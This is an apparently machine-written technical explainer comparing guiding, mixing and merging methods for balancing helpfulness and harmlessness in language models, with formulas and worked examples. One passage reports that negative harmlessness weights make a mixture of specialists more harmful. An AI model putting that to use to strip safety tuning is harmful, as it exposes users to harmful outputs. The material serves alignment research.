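# Guiding one frozen language model, mixing several aligned models, or merging their weights: a comparison for multi-objective alignment

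## What problem do the three methods solve?

Multi-objective alignment is language-model training for several desired qualities, or objectives, at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, when people disagree about how much each should count. The preference weights, written w, set how much each objective counts. They are never negative and sum to one. A developer can fix the preference weights before training, but then every user gets the same compromise. Guiding, mixing and merging leave them open until someone uses the model. Guiding uses scores from other models to change the word choices of one unaltered model. Mixing blends the predictions of several models, each tuned for a single objective, while merging averages the parameters of such models to make one model.

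In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked a model "What's a good way to embarrass someone publicly?" under four weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model suggested posting humiliating videos, staging a prank that goes viral and impersonating the person from a fake account. At 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, it still listed methods. At 0.3 and 0.7, it opened with a warning, gave a few methods anyway and then asked for respect for the person's privacy. With all the weight on harmlessness, it listed mockery and public shaming as things to avoid and recommended kindness. A comedy writer might want the list of pranks, while a school that offers the model to its pupils would want the advice against them.

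An average of the two wishes may suit neither user, and it can also hide errors. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities still matches the overall average of 0.5. They call the ability to follow a stated perspective or preference "steerable pluralism", and they test whether the output is faithful to what the user specified, not merely whether it changes.

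Only some pairs of objectives need an adjustable balance. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) counted how often two objectives favour different responses to the same prompt. In HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness disagreed on about 3% of response pairs, and models trained for both improved on both at every weighting. Helpfulness and brevity disagreed on 77%, and improving one generally made the other worse. On UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 rated, the count was a poor predictor of trade-offs, as objectives with little disagreement still failed to improve together. Part of the apparent conflict came from long, repetitive answers, since scores on both objectives rose once the researchers suppressed repetition. They did find a real trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, the pair used in most of the experiments on the three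 methods.

### The shared target

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. The generating program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

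A reward model scores a response on one objective. Developers usually fit it to pairs of responses that people have compared, so that a larger gap in reward means a higher probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. They then fine-tune the language model to maximize the reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model's probabilities move away from the base model's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

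Two training algorithms recur in the literature. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but uses no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. Either algorithm can produce a specialist, a copy of the base model fine-tuned for a single objective.

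A specialist can be saved as a small adapter to the original model instead of a full copy. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original parameter matrix and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. These thin matrices make up the adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, they contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix.

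With several objectives, the natural goal is to maximise the weighted sum of the rewards minus the same KL penalty. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, state this goal for any w, and its exact solution follows from the single-reward result in Rafailov and colleagues:

$$\pi_w(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\;\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

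The ideal model for weights w, written π_w, multiplies the base model's probability for each response by an exponential of the response's weighted reward, then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. For any candidate model π, the goal equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_w. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π_w are identical, so π_w maximizes the goal.

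Suppose the base model answers the question about embarrassing someone with either a list of pranks (probability 0.6) or a polite refusal (probability 0.4). The list scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and the refusal scores 0 and 1. With β = 1 and weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the weighted rewards are 1.4 for the list and 0.2 for the refusal, and the probability of the list rises to 0.83. If the user swaps the weights, it falls to 0.31. A smaller β gives the rewards more influence. At β = 0.5, the same two pairs of weights give probabilities of 0.94 and 0.12.

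Real models have far more than two answers. Z is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute, and the formula concerns whole responses while generation proceeds token by token. Practical methods therefore approximate the target. The formula also has a useful inverse, which expresses a reward through the specialist that is optimal for it:

$$r_i(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_i(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z_i(x)$$

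The last term depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect which of two responses is better. So in principle, a fully trained specialist and the base model together contain all the information about that objective that the target requires, even if the original reward model is no longer available.

The target assumes that a person's wishes are a weighted sum of separate rewards, an assumption that Zhou and colleagues list among their limitations. A weighted sum does not describe the wishes of someone who wants the most helpful answer above a fixed level of safety. Equal weights also do not give two objectives equal influence when their rewards are on different scales, for example when one reward model produces scores between −10 and 10 and another between 0 and 1.

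### Why not retrain for every weighting?

The most direct way to reach the target is to train a separate model for each w. In multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF), developers fit one reward model per objective, weight the rewards by w and run PPO on their sum.

Zhou and colleagues proposed a cheaper version, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which needs no reinforcement learning. For two objectives, it takes comparison pairs from the first, say helpfulness, and a reward model for the second, say harmlessness. With weight w on helpfulness, the training loss for each pair is −log σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and

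$$z = \frac{1}{w}\big(\beta d - (1-w)\,m\big)$$

Here d measures how far training has raised the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with the base model, and m is the preferred response's harmlessness reward minus the rejected one's. If the more helpful response is also the more harmful one, m is negative, which makes z larger, so the loss pushes the model less strongly towards that response. Zhou and colleagues prove that the optimum of this loss is the target model for the chosen w. In their measurements, a MODPO model took 4.0 GPU-hours for the safety task, against 13.8 for MORLHF, and 9.4 against 34.0 for answering long questions. MODPO's results were at least comparable in quality.

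MODPO reduces the compute needed to train each model but still requires a new model for every weighting. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, point out that there are often fewer than five objectives in practice, while users might want any of an unlimited number of weightings. In steps of 0.1, two objectives allow 11 weightings, three allow 66 and five allow 1,001. At 4.0 GPU-hours each, 1,001 models would take about 4,000 GPU-hours, whereas training one specialist per objective would require only five models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, note that a grid this coarse may not be enough, because a small change in preferences can require a noticeably different model.

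A developer could still train a few models and give each user the one trained at the preference weight nearest to theirs. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this for helpfulness and harmlessness, using MODPO to train a separate model for each weight. With models at six weights, the nearest model differed from one trained at the requested weight by an average of 1.06 points of helpfulness reward and 2.32 points of harmlessness cost. With three, the gaps were 2.01 and 2.79. Nearest-model selection is therefore a usable fallback, but training more models removed only part of the error. Another alternative is to train a single model that takes the desired balance as part of its prompt, as Rewards-in-Context does.

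### Guiding, mixing and merging

Guiding keeps the base model frozen and trains a reward model or value model for each objective. (A value model uses an unfinished response to predict the reward that the finished one will get.) At each step, the program adds the weighted scores to the base model's log-probabilities and picks the next token from the result. In GenARM, a common form of guiding, each reward model is itself a small language model whose log-probabilities serve as token scores. Lin and colleagues replaced the separate reward models with a single one that takes w as an input, and *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) later did the same.

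Mixing requires specialists and runs all of them in parallel. Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), raises each specialist's probability for a token to the power of that specialist's preference weight, multiplies the results and picks the token with the highest product. This is equivalent to picking the token with the highest weighted average of the specialists' logits. The user can change the weights between requests without any training.

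Merging also starts from specialists, but combines them before generation. Rame and colleagues fine-tune one network per reward from a shared starting point, then take a weighted average of the parameters, leaving a single ordinary model to answer requests. The developer can set the averaging coefficients equal to the preference weights or choose them by testing several combinations on sample prompts. Unlike averaging logits, averaging parameters does not follow from the target formula, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues treat it as a working hypothesis that merged models perform well, and support it mainly by experiment.

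| Method, for k objectives | What developers train | What must be loaded to answer | Where w enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (MORLHF, MODPO) | One language model per weighting, plus reward models | One language model | The training objective |
| Guiding | k reward or value models (one in PARM and UniARM) | The base model and the reward or value models | The scores added to the base model's log-probabilities |
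| Mixing | k specialists | k specialists | The average of the logits, at every token |
| Merging | k specialists | One merged model | The average of the parameters, before generation |

### Measuring a range of trade-offs

Each method yields a different model for each weighting w, so a single score cannot describe the method. Researchers instead run it at many weightings and plot the average reward on each objective. Lin and colleagues, for example, used eleven weightings for helpfulness and harmlessness. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result dominates, so no result on it can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The true front is unknown in experiments, so researchers use the term for the best results they have found.

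Consider four invented results, with higher scores better on both objectives:

| Result | Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.0 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| B | 0.6, 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 |
| C | 0.3, 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| D | 0.0, 1.0 | 1 | 5 | 5.0 |

B beats C on both objectives, so the front consists of A, B and D.

Hypervolume is the size of the region that the results dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. In the example, each result covers a rectangle that starts at the reference point (0, 0). Together the rectangles cover 5 + 9 + 1 = 15 units, and C adds nothing to this total. A larger hypervolume means better or more widely spread results, but the number depends on the reference point and the reward scales. Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between the front and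 an ideal point, so lower is better. With an ideal point of (5, 5), the example would score 25 − 15 = 10.

Mean inner product is the average of the weighted sums in the last column, (5.0 + 3.6 + 2.0 + 5.0) / 4 = 3.9. Xie and colleagues use it to judge how well outputs match the requested preferences, which hypervolume does not measure. If the four results were reversed, so that a request for pure helpfulness produced D and a request for pure harmlessness produced A, the hypervolume would still be 15, but the mean inner product would drop to about 1.8.

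The mean inner product also rises when a model is better overall, so a high value does not prove control. A model whose answers did not depend on w could score 4 on both objectives every time. Its hypervolume would be 16 and its mean inner product 4.0, both higher than in the example.

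## How is a frozen model guided by several reward or value models?

Guiding adds a weighted sum of scores, one per objective, to the base model's log-probability for each candidate token. As a formula, the token's new probability is:

$$\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y_{\le t})\Big)$$

Here y_{<t} is the response so far, s_i is the score for objective i after appending the candidate token y_t, and Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one. Logits can replace log-probabilities because they differ only by a constant that cancels. A guide is the reward or value model that supplies a score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the same rule for a single reward and attributes most of the differences between guiding methods to how they define or approximate the score.

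In this invented example, a user asks how to embarrass someone publicly, and the response so far is "You could". Only four tokens can follow, and β = 1. The weights are listed with helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

| Next token | Base probability | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Guided probability, w = (0.8, 0.2) | Guided probability, w = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
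| post | 0.50 | 2 | −2 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| joke | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| talk | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| forgive | 0.05 | −1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

With most of the weight on helpfulness, "post" has a weighted score of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2. The program multiplies the token's base probability of 0.50 by e^1.2, or 3.32, which gives 1.66. The same calculation gives 0.67, 0.18 and 0.03 for the other tokens, and dividing each result by the total of 2.54 gives the probabilities in the table. With the weights swapped, "forgive" has the highest weighted score, 1.4, but "joke" is still the most likely token because its base probability is six times that of "forgive". Halving β doubles the influence of the scores, and "forgive" then has the highest probability, 0.40.

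Real scores are harder to obtain. The ideal model π_w from the previous section depends on the rewards of whole responses, so a token's probability should depend on the responses it can lead to:

$$\pi_w(y_t|x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big)\Big]$$

The expectation E is an average over all the ways the base model might finish the response after that token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) treats such an average as a kind of value function and explains that access to the true function would make sampling from the target computationally easier. A real model has far too many possible endings to add up, so practical guides use a substitute.

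### Ordinary reward models on unfinished text

The simplest substitute is the reward of the text so far. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) trained a reward model in the usual way, on pairs of finished responses with the better one labelled. At each step, their program appends each of the base model's k most likely tokens to the text and runs the reward model on each result. It multiplies each reward by a constant, adds it to the base model's output for that token, and either picks the token with the highest total or samples among the k. They used k = 10 in their main experiments and found little difference with k = 40.

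The constant in ARGS sets the strength of a single reward, as 1/β does in the rule above. To balance several objectives, a developer would replace that reward with a weighted sum of rewards.

The method assumes that the reward of an unfinished response predicts the reward of the finished one, but the reward model's training does not ensure this. The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two complete responses, so many scoring functions could fit those comparisons equally well and still give different scores to an unfinished response such as "You could joke". An unfinished response is also unlike the training examples, so its score may partly reflect the missing ending.

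Even an accurate score for the existing words would not be enough, because the same words can lead to a good or a bad response. "You could joke" could continue with friendly teasing or with advice on humiliating someone. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) report that ARGS struggled with long responses, often producing gibberish as the text grew longer. Khanov and colleagues themselves found that the average reward rose and then fell as the constant increased. They suspect that strong guidance favours tokens with an immediate reward, even when this makes the response less coherent.

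Another approach is to complete the text after each candidate token and score the result. Transfer-Q, one of the methods Xu and colleagues tested, does this for ten candidates at every step. To save time, it generates only 20 more tokens per candidate, so the reward model may still be scoring unfinished text.

ARGS is still a common baseline. For example, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) compares a newer method with it, using k = 25. Many later methods instead train guides specifically to score unfinished responses.

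### Value models trained on the base model's continuations

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines the value of an unfinished response as the average reward it would get if the base model wrote the rest. Suppose half of the base model's continuations of "You could joke" are friendly and score 2 for harmlessness, while the other half are cruel and score −2. The value is then 0, which is the harmlessness score for "joke" in the table.

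To produce training data, the base model writes responses to a set of prompts and a reward model scores each finished response. Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways to train the value model:

- In CD-FUDGE, the value model learns to predict the final reward from every unfinished stage of the response. One response is a noisy guide to the average, but the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average itself.
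- In CD-Q, the training target for an unfinished response is the average of the value model's own predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The actual reward enters only at the end. This version can also learn from responses that other models wrote, but training still requires the base model's probabilities.

When the researchers used response length as the reward, so that they could check the predictions exactly, those of CD-FUDGE were much noisier.

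To guide each token, the program calls the value model once to score every possible next token, adds these scores to the base model's logits, and samples. In block-wise Controlled Decoding, the base model instead writes K alternative blocks of M tokens. The value model scores the response up to the end of each block, and the program keeps the best block and continues from there. If a block is as long as the whole response, this amounts to writing K responses and keeping the best. The text within each block is ordinary output from the base model, and K replaces 1/β as the setting for guidance strength. In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, longer blocks gave a better balance between quality and departure from the base model, up to 32 tokens, the longest length tested.

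Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, also train a value model on responses from the frozen base model. They use TD(λ), a reinforcement-learning method whose training targets combine the final reward with the value model's predictions at later tokens. Their value model scores one continuation at a time, so the method evaluates only the k most likely tokens and assigns their average value to every other token. If k were 2 in the earlier example, with most of the weight on harmlessness, "talk" and "forgive" would have probabilities of 0.14 and 0.05, almost the same as in the base model, whereas ARGS would exclude them. The method needs the base model's output probabilities but not its parameters, and Han and colleagues used it to adapt GPT-3.5, which is available only through OpenAI's servers.

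### Combining value models

Value models are easy to combine because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. If V_i is the value for objective i, then the sum of w_i V_i is exactly the value of the combined reward, so one value model per objective is enough for any weighting. Mudgal and colleagues combined a value model for helpfulness and harmlessness with one for response length. Using only the helpfulness and harmlessness model made responses longer. Adding a length penalty prevented this but somewhat reduced helpfulness and harmlessness.

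The rule is approximate because these values predict how good a response will be if the base model finishes it without guidance, whereas in practice guidance continues to the end. The rule would be exact if the program guided only the next token. With β = 1 and all the weight on harmlessness, the exact score for "joke" is the logarithm of the average of e² and e⁻², about 1.3, while its value is 0. The exact score is higher because later guidance would make the friendly continuation more likely. Ordinary value models therefore tend to underrate tokens that could lead to either very good or very bad responses.

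Unlike ordinary values, however, exact scores are not linear in the rewards, because each is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. A developer therefore could not train one exact model per objective and add their outputs. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token goal is more restrictive than the usual goal for whole responses.

MAVIS, a more recent method by Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), also trains a small value model for each objective and combines them with the user's weights. Training aims to improve the guided model with each round, while keeping the penalty for departing from the base model. In principle, repeated rounds can reduce the mismatch, because later value models can learn from the guided model's responses. Carleton and colleagues report that MAVIS achieves better trade-offs than a single value model that takes the preference weights as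 input.

### Autoregressive reward models

GenARM avoids the separate step of training a value model. Its guide is a small language model, known as an autoregressive reward model. The reward of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that the guide, written π_r, assigns to its tokens:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

The training data are the same comparison pairs that an ordinary reward model uses. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

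$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta_r\big[\log\pi_r(y^+|x)-\log\pi_r(y^-|x)\big]\Big)$$

where β_r is a training constant. The loss resembles that of DPO but does not subtract the base model's log-probabilities. A DPO specialist expresses the reward as a change from the base model, whereas here the guide's log-probability is itself the reward.

The labels still apply only to whole responses, but every token's score contributes to the total, so training shapes the scores throughout the response. Xu and colleagues trained one guide on harmlessness comparisons and examined its scores on two answers about dealing with people who disagree. The guide gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and lower scores to "ignore" and "cruel".

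At each step, the base model and each guide run once to score the whole vocabulary. For each token, the program raises every guide's probability to the power w_i/β, multiplies the results by the base model's probability and rescales the products to sum to one. This is the general rule with each guide's log-probability as the score. The guides can be smaller than the base model. Xu and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter guides to steer a 65-billion-parameter model. To vary the balance, they raised the exponent for helpfulness from 0 to 1 while lowering the one for harmlessness from 5 to 0. The two exponents did not have a fixed sum, so a developer who wants to offer users a scale from 0 to 1 has to decide how to convert it into exponents.

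GenARM requires the reward to be a log-probability. Xu and colleagues prove that this does not limit what the guide can represent. For any reward r(x, y), subtracting the logarithm of the sum of exp(r) over all possible responses gives the logarithm of a probability distribution. The amount subtracted depends only on the prompt, so it changes neither the comparisons between responses nor the ideal model. The proof shows that a suitable guide exists, but training on a limited number of comparisons may not find it.

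Generation adds another approximation because GenARM normalises after every token, whereas the target formula multiplies the probabilities of whole responses and normalises once. GenARM can therefore give a token a high probability even if the base model and the guide give high probability to completely different words after it. The exact target would lower the token's probability because of that later disagreement.

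### One guide for all the weightings

GenARM trains a separate guide for each objective. If the helpfulness guide strongly favours "post" and the harmlessness guide strongly favours "forgive", neither has been trained to settle the conflict. Lin and colleagues argue that this can make the output deviate from the requested balance, so in PARM (2025) they train a single guide on comparisons for all the objectives.

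The preference weights enter PARM through its adapter. Between the two thin matrices of an ordinary LoRA correction, BA, PARM places a small square matrix M, giving BMA. One part of M is the same for every user and captures what the objectives have in common, while a linear layer calculates the other part from w. With a rank of 8, M has 64 entries, each of which controls an independent component of the correction. An ordinary LoRA correction is the sum of only eight such components. At generation time, the program adjusts the guide for the requested w and combines it with the base model:

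$$\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\pi_{r,w}(y_t|x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

The guide therefore learns how to combine the objectives instead of adding separate scores. Its accuracy at a given weighting depends on how well training covered similar weightings.

UniARM (2026) keeps the single guide but changes how the preference weights w affect it. Xie and colleagues argue that PARM can mix up the features that objectives share with those specific to one objective. In UniARM, all objectives use the same features, and w only rescales and shifts them. The guide's embedding layer turns a text description of each objective into a vector, and these vectors are averaged with weights w. Small matrices then convert the average into a scale γ and a shift η for each feature h, which becomes (1 + γ)h + η.

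UniARM's training data also differ. Existing reward models score both responses in each pair on every objective, which gives one label per objective and an overall label for any w. Suppose response A is 2 points more helpful than response B but 1 point less harmless. A is better overall by 0.5 points with equal weights, but B is better by 0.4 points with weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness. UniARM trains on both kinds of label with randomly chosen weightings, so its training data include examples of how to settle a conflict at a particular w. The overall labels depend on the scales of the reward models, as any weighted sum of rewards does.

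### When the user does not set fixed weights

Several recent methods keep the frozen model and the guides but set the influence of each objective differently. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* calculates the trade-off between reward and safety cost from a required level of safety, instead of tuning it manually. It then passes the combined score to any of the guiding methods above.

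Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, consider how to guide a model when nobody knows the right weight for each objective. Their method uses one value model per objective and chooses between blocks of text. Before each choice, it starts with equal weights and repeatedly shifts weight towards the objectives that are doing worst. It then keeps the block with the highest weighted value. The method aims to raise the lowest reward. As guidance gets stronger, the weight goes from being spread more evenly to falling mostly on one objective.

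*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses autoregressive reward models and keeps the user's weights, but treats them as upper limits. It models each objective as a player in a game. For each candidate token, a player chooses how much of its weighted score to apply, from none to all of it. The player benefits when the language model favours tokens that the objective scores highly, but is penalised for the influence it uses. The method looks for an equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing its choice. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting token probabilities are unique, and show that they maximise the user's weighted score minus penalties for moving away from the base model. Those penalties grow with the number of objectives, so adding objectives keeps the output closer to the base model.

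### The influence of the base model

Every version of the token rule includes the base model's probability as a factor, so a guide mostly re-ranks tokens that were already plausible. If one token has a base probability of 0.5 and another 0.001, the second token's weighted score, divided by β, must exceed the first's by 6.2 for the two to become equally likely.

Methods that consider only a few candidates have a stricter limit. With k = 10, ARGS can never pick the eleventh most likely token, however high its reward. In block-wise decoding, a kind of continuation that the base model writes 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of appearing in at least one of 16 blocks, and the value model cannot select it unless it appears. A guide can therefore make polite refusals more common in a model that sometimes refuses, but it can do little if the base model almost never does.

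Autoregressive reward models score the entire vocabulary, so a small enough β lets them promote any token. The reward model's predictions then determine most of the text. If the reward model is much smaller than the base model, the response may lose the base model's knowledge and fluency.

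## How are the predictions of several aligned models mixed?

Mixing needs no separate guides, because each specialist can stand in for its reward model. To derive multi-objective decoding (MOD), Shi and colleagues replace each reward in the target formula with β log(π_i/π_base), leaving out the term that depends only on the prompt:

$$\pi_w(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\log\frac{\pi_i(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)}\Big)\;=\;\prod_i \pi_i(y|x)^{w_i}$$

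The target formula divides the rewards by β, so β cancels. The base model also cancels because the preference weights sum to one. The log-probability of a response is therefore the weighted average of the specialists' log-probabilities, up to a constant, and a developer can calculate it without the reward models or the base model.

Suppose a base model can give only three responses to a request: a bland one, a helpful one and a harmless one. Let β = 1. The helpfulness reward is ln 4 for the helpful response and 0 for the others, and the harmlessness reward is ln 4 for the harmless response and 0 for the others. The helpfulness specialist multiplies the base probability of the helpful response by 4 and rescales, and the harmlessness specialist does the same for the harmless one. With equal weights, the results are:

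| Response | Base model | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Exact target | Product rule | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0.50 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.286 |
| Helpful | 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.357 |
| Harmless | 0.25 | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.357 |

For the exact target, the helpful and harmless responses each have a weighted reward of half of ln 4, which doubles their base probability to 0.5, the same as the bland response. After rescaling, each of the three has probability one third. The product rule multiplies the two specialists' probabilities and takes the square root, which gives 0.286 for every response and matches the target after rescaling. Averaging the probabilities instead makes the bland response less likely than in the target.

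The difference is larger when the specialists disagree strongly. If the helpfulness specialist gives a dangerous answer a probability of 0.5 and the harmlessness specialist gives it 0.0001, the average is 0.25, while the product is 0.007 before rescaling. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the product as seeking consensus and the average as seeking coverage. Consensus-seeking rules consistently beat averaging in the paper's text-generation tasks, but the experiments combined different prompts and model families, not specialists for different preferences.

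The formula also allows negative weights as long as the total is one. With weights of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, the mixture gives more weight to responses that are unlikely under the harmlessness specialist. Shi and colleagues found that such mixtures became more harmful as the harmlessness weight became more negative, so anyone with a harmlessness specialist could also use it to make a mixture more harmful.

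### Other penalties

The KL penalty is an f-divergence, which applies a convex function f to the ratio π/π_base and averages the result over the base model's responses. At the optimum, a specialist's reward is β f′(π_i/π_base) plus a constant, where f′ is the derivative of f. MOD averages these derivatives using the preference weights, then inverts f′ to recover a probability. For the KL penalty, f(x) = x log x and f′(x) = log x + 1, which gives the product rule. For the forward KL divergence, f(x) = −log x, and the rule becomes a weighted harmonic mean, 1/Σ(w_i/π_i). The harmonic mean falls even more sharply than the product when one specialist gives a response a low probability.

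MOD omits the target's normalising constant. With the KL penalty, this only rescales the probabilities, but with other penalties it changes their proportions. Shi and colleagues therefore prove a result about the single highest-scoring response. Among all responses whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold, it is the one the base model is most likely to write.

The method works only if f is a barrier function, meaning that its slope becomes infinite as the ratio approaches zero. An optimal specialist then gives every response a nonzero probability, and its probabilities reveal the rewards of all responses. The total variation and chi-squared penalties lack this property.

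Shi and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example that has no penalty at all:

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Equal-weight reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first specialist always gives response 1 and the second always gives response 2. The best compromise is response 3. If responses 3 and 4 swapped rewards, response 4 would be the best compromise, but both specialists would behave the same way, so no method that uses only the specialists can determine which compromise is better. Shi and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large for any penalty that is not a barrier function.

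### Mixing as a form of guiding

The product rule is a special case of guiding. In the guiding rule from the previous section, let the score for each token be the specialist's log-ratio, s_i = β log(π_i/π_base). If each π stands for a model's probability for the next token, given the prompt and the response so far, the rule becomes

$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}\prod_i\Big(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{base}}}\Big)^{w_i}=\;\prod_i\pi_i^{\,w_i}$$

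Every token gets the same probability under both descriptions. In the three-response example, the helpfulness specialist's log-ratios are −0.56, 0.83 and −0.56, which are the original rewards (0, 1.39 and 0) with 0.56 subtracted from each. A guide that produced these scores would have the same effect as the specialist.

Mixing and guiding therefore differ in the training and size of the models that produce the scores. A specialist is a fine-tuned version of the whole base model, whereas a GenARM guide can be much smaller. With GenARM, the base model's term does not cancel out, and the base model must supply the rest of the prediction.

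Proxy-tuning lies between the two. A developer fine-tunes a small model and applies the change to a large one. If P is the large model, p the small model before fine-tuning and q the small model afterwards, the next-token probability is proportional to P(q/p)^α, where α sets the strength of the change. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) derives this product from a rule that adds the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits. Shi and colleagues extend proxy-tuning to several objectives by multiplying P/p by the weighted product of several small specialists. Their justification assumes that the ratio q/p expresses a reward that applies equally well to the large model. This is a stronger assumption than ordinary mixing needs, because a small model may not encode the information needed to identify a good answer from the large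 one.

The same algebra lets a developer change the strength of the KL penalty after training. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) adds λ times the logits of one aligned model to (1 − λ) times those of its reference model. For whole responses, this is equivalent to changing β to β/λ. In the three-response example, setting λ = 2 for the helpfulness specialist raises the probability of the helpful response from 0.57 to 0.84, the same as training with β = 0.5. A mixture of specialists can use the same adjustment, but the base model then no longer cancels out, so it must run alongside them.

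### Choosing one token at a time

The product formula is exact only for whole responses, but MOD applies it to each next token. As with GenARM, the result differs from the target when the models assign the same probabilities to the next token but different probabilities to the text that follows.

*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) illustrates this with two equally weighted specialists and two-token responses. The words used here are invented. Both specialists start with "Perhaps" with probability 3/8 and "Sure" with probability 5/8. After "Perhaps", both give each of two continuations a probability of 1/2. After "Sure", the helpfulness specialist gives "here" a probability of 0.9 and "but" 0.1, while the harmlessness specialist gives "here" 0.1 and "but" 0.9.

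| First token | Probability from each specialist | Overlap between continuations | Token-by-token rule | Exact target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perhaps | 0.375 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Sure | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the sum, over all continuations, of the specialists' weighted product. After "Sure", it is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6. The exact target multiplies each first token's probability by this overlap, which gives 0.375 in both cases and hence 0.5 after rescaling. The token-by-token rule leaves the overlap out, so it chooses "Sure" too often. In general, the exact rule is

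$$\pi_w(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\prod_i\pi_i(y_t|x,y_{<t})^{w_i}\;\cdot\;F(x,y_{\le t})$$

where F is the overlap between all the ways in which the specialists might finish the response. It equals 1 if they agree completely on the rest and approaches 0 as they diverge.

Always picking the most likely token, as MOD does in its simplest form, can also miss the best response. If the specialists' probabilities after "Sure" were 0.95 and 0.05, the program would still begin with "Sure". Each complete response beginning with "Sure" would then have a product of 0.136, compared with 0.188 for either response beginning with "Perhaps". MOD can instead use beam search, which keeps several partial responses and compares them later, but its main experiments kept only one.

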